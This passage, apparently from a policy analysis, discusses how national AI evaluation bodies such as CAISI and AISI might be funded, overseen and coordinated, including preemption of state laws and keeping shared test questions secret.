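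OpenAI has an obvious interest in these terms, because it would answer to one national body that could not stop its products and would no longer face separate rules in California, New York and Illinois. It had also talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power when the White House was shifting work to the security agencies. The plan could still have value, since mandatory tests and published findings could embarrass OpenAI as easily as its rivals. The timing is a greater concern. Testing would become mandatory only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so if Congress passed the framework and then underfunded the centre, the state laws could disappear before mandatory testing began. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the centre had completed a set number of mandatory evaluations.

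The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the NSA's standards. These centres already work for the government, so using them would be quicker than setting up a new laboratory, much as California found it quicker to borrow university teams. But they would assess only the standards, and the agencies would still decide on each model. The centres also depend on the Defense Department for contracts, which could make them reluctant to criticise a standard it favours.

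Governments could share the cost of building hard tasks. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on evaluation methods and to share research findings. AISI and CAISI also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer. Despite the memorandum, the White House asked companies in September to keep new models from AISI.

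Governments can share methods more safely than test questions, because every extra copy makes a leak more likely, and a leaked question may end up in a model's training data. It would be practical for each laboratory to build some tasks to a common standard, keep them secret, and run its partners' models on them. A small country could then contribute a few good tests without paying for a laboratory the size of AISI, as long as the companies or their governments provided the models.
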